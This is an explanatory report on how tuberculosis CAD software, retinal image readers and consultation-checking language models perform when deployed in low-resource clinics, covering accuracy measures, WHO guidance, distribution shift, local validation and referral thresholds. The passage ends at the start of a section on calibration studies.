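# Diagnostic AI in low-resource clinics: performance after deployment, local calibration and oversight with few experts

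## The clinics, the tools and the measures of accuracy

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a medical image or consultation notes and returns an assessment of the patient, such as a score for tuberculosis or a warning that a prescription looks wrong. Clinics in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia use it for work done elsewhere by radiologists, eye specialists or senior doctors. A tool has usually performed well in a study before it reaches a clinic. Its performance there depends on the clinic's patients, equipment and staff, and the clinics with the most to gain often have nobody on site who could tell whether it is still performing well.

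Staff shortages explain most of the demand. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. In a country like Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the everyday care. They are mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, and they often see patients without a doctor present. Specialists are scarcer still. In Adamawa State, in north-eastern Nigeria, the public sector had two certified radiologists in 2022 for an estimated 4.5 million people. If each read 100 chest X-rays every working day and did nothing else, together they would read about 50,000 a year, or one for every 90 inhabitants.

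Having no one to read X-rays matters for tuberculosis because many patients have no symptoms that point to the disease. Tuberculosis made an estimated 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million, according to *Bridging the analog divide*, a 2026 comparison of film and digital X-rays. Asking patients about coughing misses most people with the disease, because over 60% report no cough at all and more than 80% do not report one lasting over two weeks, the most common reason for referral. A chest X-ray picks up many of these people, but only if a person or software can read it.

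### What the tools take in and put out

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that reads a digital chest X-ray and gives a score for signs of tuberculosis. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, rate it the most mature use of AI in diagnosing the disease. The score runs from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, depending on the product, and often comes with a coloured map of the areas that raised it. A higher score means that tuberculosis is more likely, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of disease. The clinic or the manufacturer picks a threshold, and anyone who scores at or above it is referred for a further test, usually Xpert, a rapid molecular test on sputum. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) cites speed as another advantage, because the score is available immediately and staff can act on it during the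 same visit.

Retinal image readers are software that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. People with diabetes can lose their sight from it before they notice anything wrong. A nurse or technician takes the photograph with a special camera, and the software gives either a grade of disease or a result of "refer" or "do not refer". Some images are too poor for the software or a human reader to judge and are called ungradable. No cheap laboratory test can confirm a positive result, as Xpert can for tuberculosis, so the patient has to travel to an eye specialist.

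Language models that check consultations read the clinical officer's notes on the complaint, the examination, the proposed diagnosis and the treatment. They return written comments, for example that the notes don't show whether the officer asked about pregnancy, or that the dose is too high for a child. CAD and retinal readers give an opinion on an image before anyone has made a diagnosis, whereas a consultation checker comments on a clinician's provisional decision. It also has no single score with a threshold that a clinic can raise or lower. The usual measures of accuracy still apply, with consultations that contain a serious error taking the place of people who have the disease.

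### Measuring accuracy: one thousand X-rays

Suppose that 1,000 adults have a chest X-ray at a clinic and that 228 of them (22.8%) have tuberculosis. Researchers need a reference standard to determine that figure, meaning a test or expert judgement that they treat as the right answer. For tuberculosis they normally use Xpert or a laboratory culture of sputum. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which researchers commonly treat as the minimum for a tuberculosis triage test.

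Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. At 90% sensitivity, the software flags 205 of the 228 people with tuberculosis and misses 23. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag. At 70% specificity, the software correctly leaves 540 of the 772 people without it unflagged and wrongly flags 232. The clinic therefore has 437 people to test, of whom 205 have tuberculosis. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 47%.

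Then a team takes the same software, with the same threshold, to villages where 0.7% of adults have tuberculosis.

| Per 1,000 people X-rayed | Clinic, 22.8% prevalence | Villages, 0.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 228 | 7 |
| True alarms | 205 | 6 |
| Missed cases | 23 | 1 |
| False alarms | 232 | 298 |
| Rightly not flagged | 540 | 695 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 2% |

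Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic and the villages, but a positive result is much less likely to mean tuberculosis in the villages. Staff use about two Xpert tests for each person they find with tuberculosis in the clinic, compared with nearly fifty in the villages. A programme that budgets for the villages using the clinic's results will run out of tests, and its staff may well stop taking positive results seriously.

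All of these figures apply to one threshold. A lower threshold catches more people with the disease but sends more healthy people for testing, and a higher one does the reverse. To compare products without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The clinic's 228 people with tuberculosis and 772 without it form 176,016 possible pairs with one person from each group. An AUC of 0.90 means that the person with tuberculosis has the higher score in about 90% of those pairs. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.50. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it helps in choosing between products but is nearly useless for running a clinic, where staff need to know how many people they will test and how many cases they will miss at the threshold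 they use.

The reference standard is itself imperfect, and its faults affect every measure above. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) that many people in a screening campaign cannot produce sputum, which leaves their true status unknown. Where this is common, or where the patients are children, WHO accepts a composite standard that combines laboratory tests with clinical findings. For retinal readers, the reference standard is typically the judgment of human graders, and for consultation checkers, that of a panel of doctors. These experts often disagree, so some of the error attributed to a tool may be theirs.

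### WHO's position on CAD

WHO (2021) opened the way for CAD with a recommendation that the software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for screening and triage. Screening means looking for disease in a group at risk, whether or not its members feel ill, and triage means sorting people who have come to a health facility. The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO advises screening. It is conditional, and WHO graded the certainty of the evidence as low.

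According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the guideline panel looked at independent evaluations of three products (CAD4TB from the Netherlands, INSIGHT CXR from South Korea and qXR from India) without knowing which results came from which product. For each product, the evaluators set the threshold at the score that gave 90% sensitivity, then compared the resulting specificity with that of human readers. The specificity ranges for the software and the human readers overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. The panel added that the comparison might overstate how accurate human readers are in practice, since in many clinics general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays.

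This counts in the software's favour, but the method also gave the products an advantage they lack in a clinic that has just installed them. The evaluators already knew who had tuberculosis, so they could find the score that yields 90% sensitivity. A new clinic does not know which of its patients have the disease, and the same score may give 80% or 97% sensitivity there. The panel also had no data on how well CAD distinguishes tuberculosis from other lung disease. A human reader may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart. Several products now mark other findings, but the 2021 recommendation was not based on them.

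WHO has since widened the choice of products. Six met its standards in a later round of independent testing, according to the official announcement, reprinted by EATG, a European HIV patients' group, as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2025) repeats the recommendation, still conditional, in a guideline on tuberculosis and comorbidities. The recommendation still excludes children under 15, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

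A single CAD product may have to work in populations with very different prevalence of tuberculosis. WHO's current guidance strongly recommends screening close contacts of tuberculosis patients, people living with HIV, prisoners and miners exposed to silica. It conditionally recommends screening the general population where prevalence is 0.5% or more and, where it is 0.1% or more, people with risk factors who seek care. WHO's guideline panel put the usual prevalence among triage patients much higher, at 10–20%.

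The 2025 target product profiles, which tell developers what accuracy a new screening test should reach, turn on the arithmetic of the villages. WHO asks that at least 5% of the people who go on to diagnostic testing should have tuberculosis, and that screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of the cases in the population. For a test that does the whole job of screening in one step, this leads to a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity where prevalence is 1%. The optimal figures are 95% and 95%, for prevalence down to 0.25%. WHO also describes two alternatives:

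- a test with at least 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, which a second screening test then backs up;
- a cheap, portable test with only 60% sensitivity but 98% specificity, for places that existing tools do not reach. WHO accepts that screening with such a test might find just half of the cases.

The software in the example falls well short of these targets in the villages, where 2% of the people it flags have the disease. Raising that share to 5% without losing sensitivity would require increasing specificity from 70% to about 88%.

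In the profiles, WHO says that people with signs or symptoms of tuberculosis should go straight to diagnostic testing, without a screening step. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 recommendation, which allows CAD for triage, often of these same people. The profiles address makers of new tests and do not withdraw the recommendation. For a clinic with plenty of Xpert cartridges, following the profiles is safer, because all 23 people with missed cases in the example would have been tested. Where cartridges run short, staff will have to ration them, and a CAD score is probably a better basis for that than a guess.

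### Five kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. Nguyen and colleagues warn that changes in patients, imaging devices or prevalence can substantially alter a product's performance after deployment. Distinguishing these kinds of shift is useful because they harm performance in different ways.

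A clinic that mainly treats people with HIV may install software that its makers tested mostly on adults without HIV. Tuberculosis often looks different on the X-rays of people with HIV, and of older people, so the software may miss more of it. The difference is especially large in children, whose disease tends to show as swollen lymph nodes inside the chest and much less often as the cavities common in adults. Researchers were concerned about such differences, so they compared five CAD products on patients from seven countries.

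*Different prevalence.* Tuberculosis is less prevalent in the villages than in the clinic. Lower prevalence alone would reduce only the positive predictive value. But WHO also expects earlier disease in screening populations, with fainter signs on the X-ray, so sensitivity may drop at the same threshold too. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), who evaluated CAD in community case-finding, describe the data on its usefulness there as limited, although the greatest burden of undetected tuberculosis is in the community.

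A clinic's equipment may differ from the equipment its software was built for. For example, a health centre with an old film machine may photograph its printed X-rays and feed the photographs to software built for digital images. WHO's panel could not say whether its recommendation applies to film. WHO's draft technical specification for manufacturers (2024) restricts computer-aided detection (CAD) to images from digital X-ray machines. A new detector, a different exposure setting or dust on the lens of a retinal camera can cause a milder mismatch.

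A man who recovered from tuberculosis six years ago comes in with a chest infection. His X-ray shows scars in the upper lungs, and the software gives him a high score. That pattern would usually mean active disease in a district where few people have had tuberculosis before, but it often means old, cured disease where many have had it. Nguyen and colleagues list previous tuberculosis and chronic lung disease among the causes of false positives.

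A software update can change the score the same X-ray receives. If an X-ray that used to score 60 now scores 48, a clinic with a threshold of 50 might send home a person it would previously have tested. Implementers in South Africa and Bangladesh have found that both the spread of scores and the best threshold differ between versions of the same product. Studies of version differences include *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*.

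The AUC helps to show why these cases need different remedies. If an update lowers everybody's score but keeps patients in the same order, the AUC stays the same and a new threshold fixes the problem. Old scars raise healthy people's scores above those of sick people, which lowers the AUC. No threshold can correct that order, though a question about earlier treatment might help the clinician interpret the score. A pure change in prevalence involves no fault in the software and changes only the number of tests to pay for. A clinic that monitors only the share of flagged people who turn out to have tuberculosis could not tell old scars from a fall in prevalence, since both lower that share. The update would normally raise it, so the software would seem to have improved while it missed more sick people.

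### Oversight

Oversight of a diagnostic tool involves checking individual results, checking the tool over time, and having the power to stop its use. A clinic can have one of these without the others.

Checks on single results are strongest where a confirmatory test exists. Xpert will identify most of the 232 false alarms in the example within hours or days, but it does not help the 23 people the software missed, because nobody tests them. Even where CAD replaces the radiologist, WHO expects a trained radiographer to take the image, judge its quality and notice foreign objects or implants that could cause the software to misread it. With a consultation checker, the clinical officer whose notes the model reviews must also decide whether the model's comment is right, even though the clinic installed the model because officers sometimes make clinical mistakes.

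Checking the tool over time means repeatedly comparing its results with a reference standard, both in people it flagged and in people it did not. Nguyen and colleagues call for programmes to track the software version and verify accuracy again after any substantial update. How much expert time this takes depends on the tool. For CAD, a laboratory with Xpert can supply most of the reference results without a radiologist. For retinal images and consultations, the reference results have to come from specialists, who are in short supply.

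The people who can stop a tool often work far from the clinic that uses it. Some CAD products come with a default threshold that a programme can change only together with the manufacturer, and many run on the manufacturer's servers. WHO can remove a product from its list of prequalified devices, but its draft specification leaves health ministries and programme managers to establish whether the software benefits a given population. In a district with no radiologist, a clinic that switches off its CAD software has nobody to read its X-rays, so it first needs another way of choosing whom to test.

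## Testing a tool on the patients it will serve

Before relying on CAD, a programme can test it on its own patients, which researchers call local validation. Staff X-ray everyone who would normally qualify, withhold the software's scores from clinicians, and collect sputum from every patient whatever the score. Once the laboratory has established who has tuberculosis, the programme can compare the scores with the diagnoses and calculate sensitivity and specificity at any threshold. Teams in Africa and Asia have run several local validations, and the results differ enough that one country's figures are a poor guide to another's.

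### Whom to enrol

A validation study measures a tool's accuracy only for the kind of patient it enrols. *An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest x-ray algorithms* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2024) enrolled adults who came to outpatient clinics in seven countries with at least two weeks of cough. Its results are useful to a clinic that uses CAD for triage, but much less so to a team planning a village campaign, where most people with tuberculosis have no such cough. The study also excluded anyone who had finished tuberculosis treatment in the previous 12 months. A clinic that will X-ray these patients, who have recent scars, should include them in its own test.

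The label "screening" can mislead readers about which people a study tested. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) tested a screening product in Lusaka, Zambia, but 91.5% of the people in their sample reported at least one symptom.

Everyone enrolled needs the confirming test. If a clinic takes sputum only from people the software flags, it won't find the cases the software misses, so it will calculate a sensitivity of 100%. This error is called verification bias. National tuberculosis surveys have a milder form of it because survey teams usually ask for sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

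*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of this kind from Lesotho. There were usable results for 5,304 participants, 154 of whom had tuberculosis, while another 33,284 had no sputum result. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65% among the people tested. If 67 of the untested people had tuberculosis, and the software flagged ten of them and correctly left 95% of the other untested people unflagged, its sensitivity across the whole survey would be 67% and its specificity 91%.

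Researchers disagree about the direction of this bias. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) expected a South African survey of similar design to overestimate both measures. Nzimande and colleagues expected specificity to be underestimated. The second view is more convincing because most of the untested people had clear X-rays and would have scored low. A Ugandan screening study was designed to avoid the problem by measuring accuracy in everyone screened.

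### How to establish who is ill

Worodria and colleagues counted patients as having tuberculosis if either Xpert or a sputum culture was positive, and as free of it only after a negative Xpert and at least two negative cultures. They excluded 308 people whose results were missing or unclear. Culture takes weeks and requires a good laboratory, so a clinic may want to validate a tool against Xpert alone. Xpert would have missed 65 of the 897 people with tuberculosis in this study, and 11 of 35 in Tanzania. A validation based on Xpert alone would count these people as free of tuberculosis and their high scores as false alarms.

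Even culture misses some disease. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026) followed 250 adults in Cape Town who had no symptoms but shared a household with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. They diagnosed six at the start, and in four of those the diagnosis depended on a culture of induced sputum, which patients cough up after inhaling a salty mist. Another 12 were diagnosed after a median of 32 months. Everyone also had a PET–CT scan at the start, which shows much more than an X-ray. Of the 29 people whose first scan looked like tuberculosis, 12 were among the 18 eventually treated for it.

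Some of CAD's false positives are therefore people with real disease that laboratory tests haven't yet detected, so measured specificity is somewhat too low. Few clinics have access to PET–CT. A cheaper check is to call patients back after three months and repeat the tests, as Worodria and colleagues did in five of their seven countries.

Human readers are a weaker reference standard than laboratory tests because they disagree. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, six certified readers looked at 1,097 X-rays. Their agreement on which findings were consistent with tuberculosis had a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A product that matched one reader perfectly would therefore often contradict another.

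A clinic should also record every X-ray that the software fails to process. CAD4TB returned an error or an invalid result for 91 people in the seven-country study, and DrAid, a Vietnamese product, did so for 111. The researchers excluded these people to compare all the products on the same images. That is reasonable in a comparison, but clinic staff still have to decide what to do with a patient who has no score.

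### How many patients, and the case–control shortcut

The number of people with tuberculosis limits how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points either way, a study needs

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138

people with the disease. This is the minimum that Qin and colleagues took from WHO's calibration toolkit. A clinic where 22.8% of patients have tuberculosis would reach it after enrolling about 600 people. In villages with a prevalence of 0.7%, it would take nearly 20,000. Subgroups raise the number further. If a quarter of the people with tuberculosis also have HIV, measuring sensitivity equally well in that quarter takes about 550 people with tuberculosis.

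Researchers avoid this problem by reusing finished surveys. They build a case–control sample from all or most of the people found to have tuberculosis (the cases) and a random selection of those who were not (the controls). Qin and colleagues ran 12 products on the X-rays of 258 cases and 516 controls from South Africa's national survey, which had screened 35,191 people. Scott and colleagues pooled five South African community studies to obtain 501 cases and 938 controls. Their pool seems to include the national survey, so the two studies are not fully independent.

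Such a sample can yield sensitivity, specificity and AUC, because these don't depend on the ratio of cases to controls. It cannot show the positive predictive value, which depends on that ratio. In the South African sample, INSIGHT CXR flagged about 90% of the cases and 32% of the controls. The researchers had chosen two controls for every case, so 58% of the people flagged had tuberculosis. At the 2% prevalence the researchers used to model a real programme, about 5% would have it.

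Both teams drew their controls at random from people in the same studies as the cases. Many of those people had symptoms or abnormal X-rays, so the test was much harder than it would have been with healthy hospital staff as controls. But any selection effects in the original survey, including any verification bias, carry over to the sample.

Case–control samples can still be too small for the comparison a reader wants to make. Qin and colleagues calculated that comparing 12 products would require 291 cases, more than they had. INSIGHT CXR had the highest AUC (0.902), followed by Nexus, a South African product (0.897), and qXR (0.878). A programme has good reason to avoid RADIFY, whose specificity was only 32.5% when its sensitivity was closest to 90%, but no good reason to prefer INSIGHT CXR to Nexus.

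### One threshold in seven countries

Worodria and colleagues recruited participants in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam between 2021 and 2023. They analysed data from 3,927 adults. Of these, 22.8% had tuberculosis, 21.2% had previously had it, and 12.9% had HIV. An independent organisation, FIND, ran the software, and the manufacturers had no access to the images. For each product, the researchers looked for the single threshold that gave 90% sensitivity across all seven countries.

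| Product | Threshold (scale) | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 36.31 (0–100) | 73.8% | 0.819 |
| qXR | 0.289 (0–1) | 70.3% | 0.801 |
| INSIGHT CXR | 8.25 (0–100) | 70.0% | 0.800 |
| DrAid | 0.2149 (0–1) | 67.9% | 0.789 |
| Genki | 0.06667 (0–1) | 64.8% | 0.774 |

Three products reached the usual minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Thresholds differ between products, so a programme cannot apply one product's threshold to another. For example, a score of 30 out of 100 is well above the threshold for INSIGHT CXR but below the one for CAD4TB.

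The published AUCs probably understate how well the products rank patients. Apart from rounding, each product's AUC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in the table. For CAD4TB, the average of 90% and 73.8% is 81.9%. This happens when an AUC is calculated from yes-or-no results at one threshold. An AUC calculated from the scores themselves uses every threshold and is usually higher. Comparing the published AUCs with those from other studies would therefore be a mistake, but the specificities do not have this problem.

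The journal version, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,901 people and adds two products, InferRead and Radify. The same three products reach the target, and CAD4TB still has the highest specificity, at 73.5%. The lowest specificity at 90% sensitivity is now 30.9%. A programme that bought a product just because it was on the market could test more than twice as many healthy people as one that chose well.

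Accuracy differed widely among the seven countries, which the average does not show. With the CAD4TB threshold fixed at 36.31, sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5% in the best country, and specificity ranged from 67% to 83.6%. South Africa was the only country where the product met both parts of the target, with 93.3% sensitivity and 71.6% specificity. This is surprising because the South African patients had the highest rates of both HIV (37.7%) and previous tuberculosis (32.3%), the two conditions that most impair CAD's performance. A list of local risk factors is evidently not enough to predict how a product will perform.

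### A misplaced threshold or weaker discrimination

A tool can perform poorly at a new site because all its scores run higher or lower there, as they may after a software update. The programme can correct this by moving the threshold. Poor results can also come from weaker discrimination, as happens with old scars, meaning that the scores of sick and healthy people overlap more. Moving the threshold then reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

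A programme can tell the two problems apart by holding sensitivity at 90% in each group of patients and comparing the specificities. Worodria and colleagues did this for CAD4TB, giving each country or group its own threshold.

| Group | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | False alarms per 100 people without tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar | 76.7–80.9% | 19–23 |
| All participants | 73.8% | 26 |
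| Men | 73.0% | 27 |
| Philippines, Uganda, India | 64.4–68.3% | 32–36 |
| Women | 63.8% | 36 |
| People with previous tuberculosis | 58.2% | 42 |
| Tanzania | 47.6% | 52 |
| People with HIV | 46% | 54 |

The shared threshold was too low for Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar. Sensitivity there was above 90%, and raising the threshold brought specificity well above the target. In South Africa, lowering sensitivity from 93.3% to 90% means missing three more of the 90 people with tuberculosis but avoiding at least about 20 unnecessary Xpert tests among the other 387 people. A programme with plenty of Xpert cartridges might reasonably keep the shared threshold.

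At the shared threshold, the software missed too many tuberculosis cases in Tanzania and among people with HIV. In Tanzania it caught 28 of the 35 people with the disease. Reaching 90% meant catching three or four more, but at the threshold that did so, the software wrongly flagged 99 of the 189 people without tuberculosis, compared with at most 62 at the shared threshold.

The Tanzanian figure is uncertain, though, because the sample included only 35 cases. The threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the scores of the few patients whose disease shows least on an X-ray, so one unusual image could change it substantially. The published margin of error for specificity, 40.3% to 55%, covers only chance differences among the people without tuberculosis, not the uncertainty in the threshold. On the same patients, qXR reached a specificity of 64%, so the weak result may be partly due to CAD4TB,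 and changing products might help. INSIGHT CXR met the target in five of the seven countries, more than any other product.

All of these specificities are also likely to be slightly too high. The researchers chose each group's threshold and measured its performance on the same people, so the threshold partly fits chance patterns in that sample. A programme can check for this by choosing a threshold from its first few hundred patients and measuring accuracy on the next few hundred.

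### Why the software ranks some patients badly

Worodria and colleagues suggest that people with more bacteria in their sputum have disease that is easier to see. Xpert gives a rough measure of the bacterial DNA it detects. In Tanzania, the amount was medium or high in only a quarter of positive results, compared with 56% overall and 75% in Madagascar. People with HIV also often have few bacteria, and less visible lung damage. Sick people in these groups therefore get low scores.

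Previous tuberculosis has the opposite effect to HIV, since old scars give healthy people high scores. Both reduce specificity when sensitivity is held at 90%. A low score offers little reassurance when a coughing patient has HIV. For someone with old scars, a high score is weak evidence of active disease, and comparing the X-ray with an earlier one would help, if the clinic has one.

Some of this difficulty comes from the X-rays themselves, and human readers face it too. Worodria and colleagues did not test human readers, but they cite earlier work in which readers' accuracy varied across groups in much the same way. In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study of 9,914 people in rural South Africa, a radiologist read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal.

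Scott and colleagues compared CAD4TB with expert readers in their community sample. When the readers counted any abnormality as a positive result, their sensitivity was 85.6% and their specificity 49.8%. At about the same sensitivity, CAD4TB had a specificity of 54.1%. When the readers counted only signs of active tuberculosis, their sensitivity fell to 70.7% and their specificity rose to 63.5%, while CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 80.2% at a specificity of 64.6%. The software was somewhat better than the experts under both definitions, though it fell far short of the target. Even with mediocre specificity, it may still be an improvement for a clinic with no expert reader.

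The cases that CAD misses may also be the less infectious ones. Scott and colleagues counted 44 people as probably infectious because they had visible bacteria in their sputum, live bacteria in the air they coughed out, or cavities on their X-rays. At a threshold of 5, CAD4TB flagged all 44. However, the sample was small, and including cavities in the definition favoured CAD because they are easy to see on an X-ray. A missed person may also become infectious later.

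### The same product in four studies

Four teams tested version 7 of CAD4TB and found very different thresholds for 90% sensitivity.

| Study | Who was in it | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worodria and colleagues | Clinic patients with at least two weeks of cough, seven countries | 36 | 74% |
| Nzimande and colleagues | Clinic patients with symptoms, and survey participants selected for sputum testing, Lesotho and South Africa | 21 | 65% |
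| Scott and colleagues | People in community studies, South Africa | 5 | 45% |
| Qin and colleagues | Survey participants with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, South Africa | 3 | 56% |

In the communities studied by Scott and colleagues, the tool found 62% of people with tuberculosis at the manufacturer's default threshold of 50. At the clinic threshold of 36, it would find between 62% and 76%. A new threshold solves only part of the problem, because the specificities in the table also differ. Community surveys find people earlier in their illness, often before they have symptoms, and Scott and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in people with them. How each team selected its participants also affects the comparison.

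The X-ray machine may be responsible for part of the variation. In the study by Nzimande and colleagues, the threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 across five types of machine. Some of that spread must be chance, since one machine had imaged only 17 people with tuberculosis, and differences in AUC between machines were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the South African patients were X-rayed on a machine that was not used in Lesotho, so the study cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the machine.

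In a later trial, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 people in Lesotho and South Africa. They had to reset their thresholds early on because the scores depended heavily on the equipment. They looked for earlier surveys that had used similar machines, and treated this as more important than matching the country. They used data from Lesotho's national survey to help set the threshold at the South African site, and data from a South African study to help set the one in Lesotho.

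### Subgroups to report

Previous tuberculosis lowers accuracy more consistently than any other factor. Nzimande and colleagues found an AUC of 0.76 in people with previous tuberculosis and 0.89 in everyone else, while Scott and colleagues found 0.77 and 0.84. Most of the products tested in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* also did worse in people who had had the disease before.

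The results for qXR in the study by Qin and colleagues show both faults. The product needed a threshold of 0.14 to reach 90% sensitivity in people with no earlier tuberculosis and 0.34 in people who had had it, so the shared threshold was wrong for at least one group. Even with separate thresholds, specificity was 33% in people with earlier tuberculosis and 66% in the others. In a district where many people have had tuberculosis, CAD will save few Xpert tests among those people.

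The evidence on HIV is less consistent. Scott and colleagues found an AUC of 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in people without it, and Worodria and colleagues found the low specificity in the table above. Qin and colleagues also found lower AUCs in people with HIV, but their sample had only 65 people with both HIV and tuberculosis, too few to rule out chance. Nzimande and colleagues, with 122 such people, found almost no difference (0.87 and 0.86). The rural South African study, which used older versions of CAD4TB, found no gap either. People whose treatment keeps HIV well controlled may have X-rays much like those of people without HIV, so the share of patients on treatment could explain some of the disagreement, though none of these studies settles whether it does.

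Two groups can have equal AUCs and still need different thresholds. In data from Nzimande and colleagues, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 29 in people with HIV and 9 in people without it. A single threshold of 21 would have missed more than 10% of cases in people without HIV, the group a programme would be less likely to worry about.

Performance was also worse in older people. Nzimande and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.79 in people aged 60 and over, compared with 0.92 in those under 35. The journal version of the seven-country study adds people aged 50 and over to the groups for which a separate threshold did not solve the problem. Scarring from past illness probably explains much of this. Diabetes made little difference in the seven-country study or in the one by Scott and colleagues, although earlier studies in Indonesia and Pakistan had found very low specificity in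 people with diabetes.

A local validation should report results by HIV status, previous tuberculosis, age, sex, symptoms and X-ray machine, and give the number of people with tuberculosis in each group. A small clinic will have too few cases for most of these comparisons, but it could pool its data with neighbouring clinics that use the same product, software version and type of X-ray machine. If it can't, it should at least not treat the lack of a statistically significant difference between groups as evidence that the software works equally well for everyone.

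### Children, miners and other diseases

Discrimination can fall sharply when a product is used on patients unlike those it was built for. According to the review *Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis*, researchers tested CAD4TB on the X-rays of 620 children under 13 and measured an AUC of 0.58, only slightly better than random scores. After they fine-tuned the software by training it further on children's X-rays, the AUC rose to 0.72. Unlike a new threshold, further training can change the order in which software ranks patients. Clinics usually cannot do this training themselves, and 0.72 is still well below the AUC the same product achieves in adults.

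Many former gold miners in South Africa have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by dust, which can look like tuberculosis. *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease* compared two CAD systems' readings of 501 miners' X-rays with those of occupational medicine specialists. One system detected silicosis or tuberculosis with AUCs above 0.85, and its specificity was above 70% in most comparisons. The other had high AUCs for tuberculosis and for any abnormality, but its specificity was below 70%.

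These results are useful for the study's purpose of helping to clear a backlog of lung examinations for screening and compensation. They are much less useful for deciding whom to test for tuberculosis, because the specialists did not distinguish active disease from old disease. A clinic for former miners would need to repeat the study with sputum tests.

Software that reports several diseases needs a separate validation for each. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, recruited 1,978 adults for an evaluation of two systems, one for tuberculosis and one for chest abnormalities in general. Xpert and culture can serve as the reference standard for tuberculosis but not for an enlarged heart or a possible tumour, so a clinic that wants to use those findings will need expert readers or further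 scans to check them.

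## Setting the referral threshold

Local testing shows how many people with tuberculosis the software would flag at each score, but the programme still has to choose the score at which staff refer a person for Xpert. Researchers call this threshold calibration when the programme bases its choice on local data and testing capacity. A programme can keep the maker's default, run a calibration study, reuse data from an old survey, or start screening and adjust the threshold as results come in. Keeping the default costs nothing, while a calibration study can take years. With the cheaper methods, however, a programme learns less about the people with tuberculosis whom it never tests.

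### The maker's default

A clinic that keeps the default threshold can start screening on the day it installs the software, but the maker chose that threshold without knowing the clinic's patients, its X-ray machine or how many Xpert tests its laboratory can run. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* that qXR's default of 0.5 would catch 79% of people with tuberculosis in a Ugandan screening programme and wrongly flag about 5% of the others. A programme with very few tests might accept those rates.

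The default threshold for CAD4TB would have done worse in the Philippines. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) followed a programme in Manila and give the default for version 7 as 60. Of 340 people there who scored at least 28 and had a positive Xpert test, 88 (26%) scored below 60. The default itself is uncertain, since Scott and colleagues took it to be 50 for the same version. A programme should ask the maker to confirm the default for the exact version it has installed.

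A threshold borrowed from published studies can fail in the same way. The rural South African programme that screened 9,914 people first ran a pilot with 1,090 of them. The pilot used a CAD4TB threshold of 60, which earlier studies in clinics suggested would catch more than 80% of cases. The software flagged only 54 of the 198 pilot X-rays that a radiologist later judged abnormal. Staff had to look for 131 people at home to collect sputum and never reached 22 of them.

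The programme then began its main phase with a threshold of 25. The low threshold and a question about symptoms together led staff to refer about 60% of all participants for sputum testing. Using the radiologist's readings, staff would have referred 2,002 people instead of 5,906. The programme's approach therefore required about 200 extra referrals for each of the 19 cases whose X-rays the radiologist read as normal. Fifteen of those 19 people also had no symptoms. The programme was a research project designed to find every kind of tuberculosis in the area, and few health services could afford to copy it. The threshold of 25 is also specific to version 5 of the software, so it cannot be carried over to other versions.

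### A calibration study

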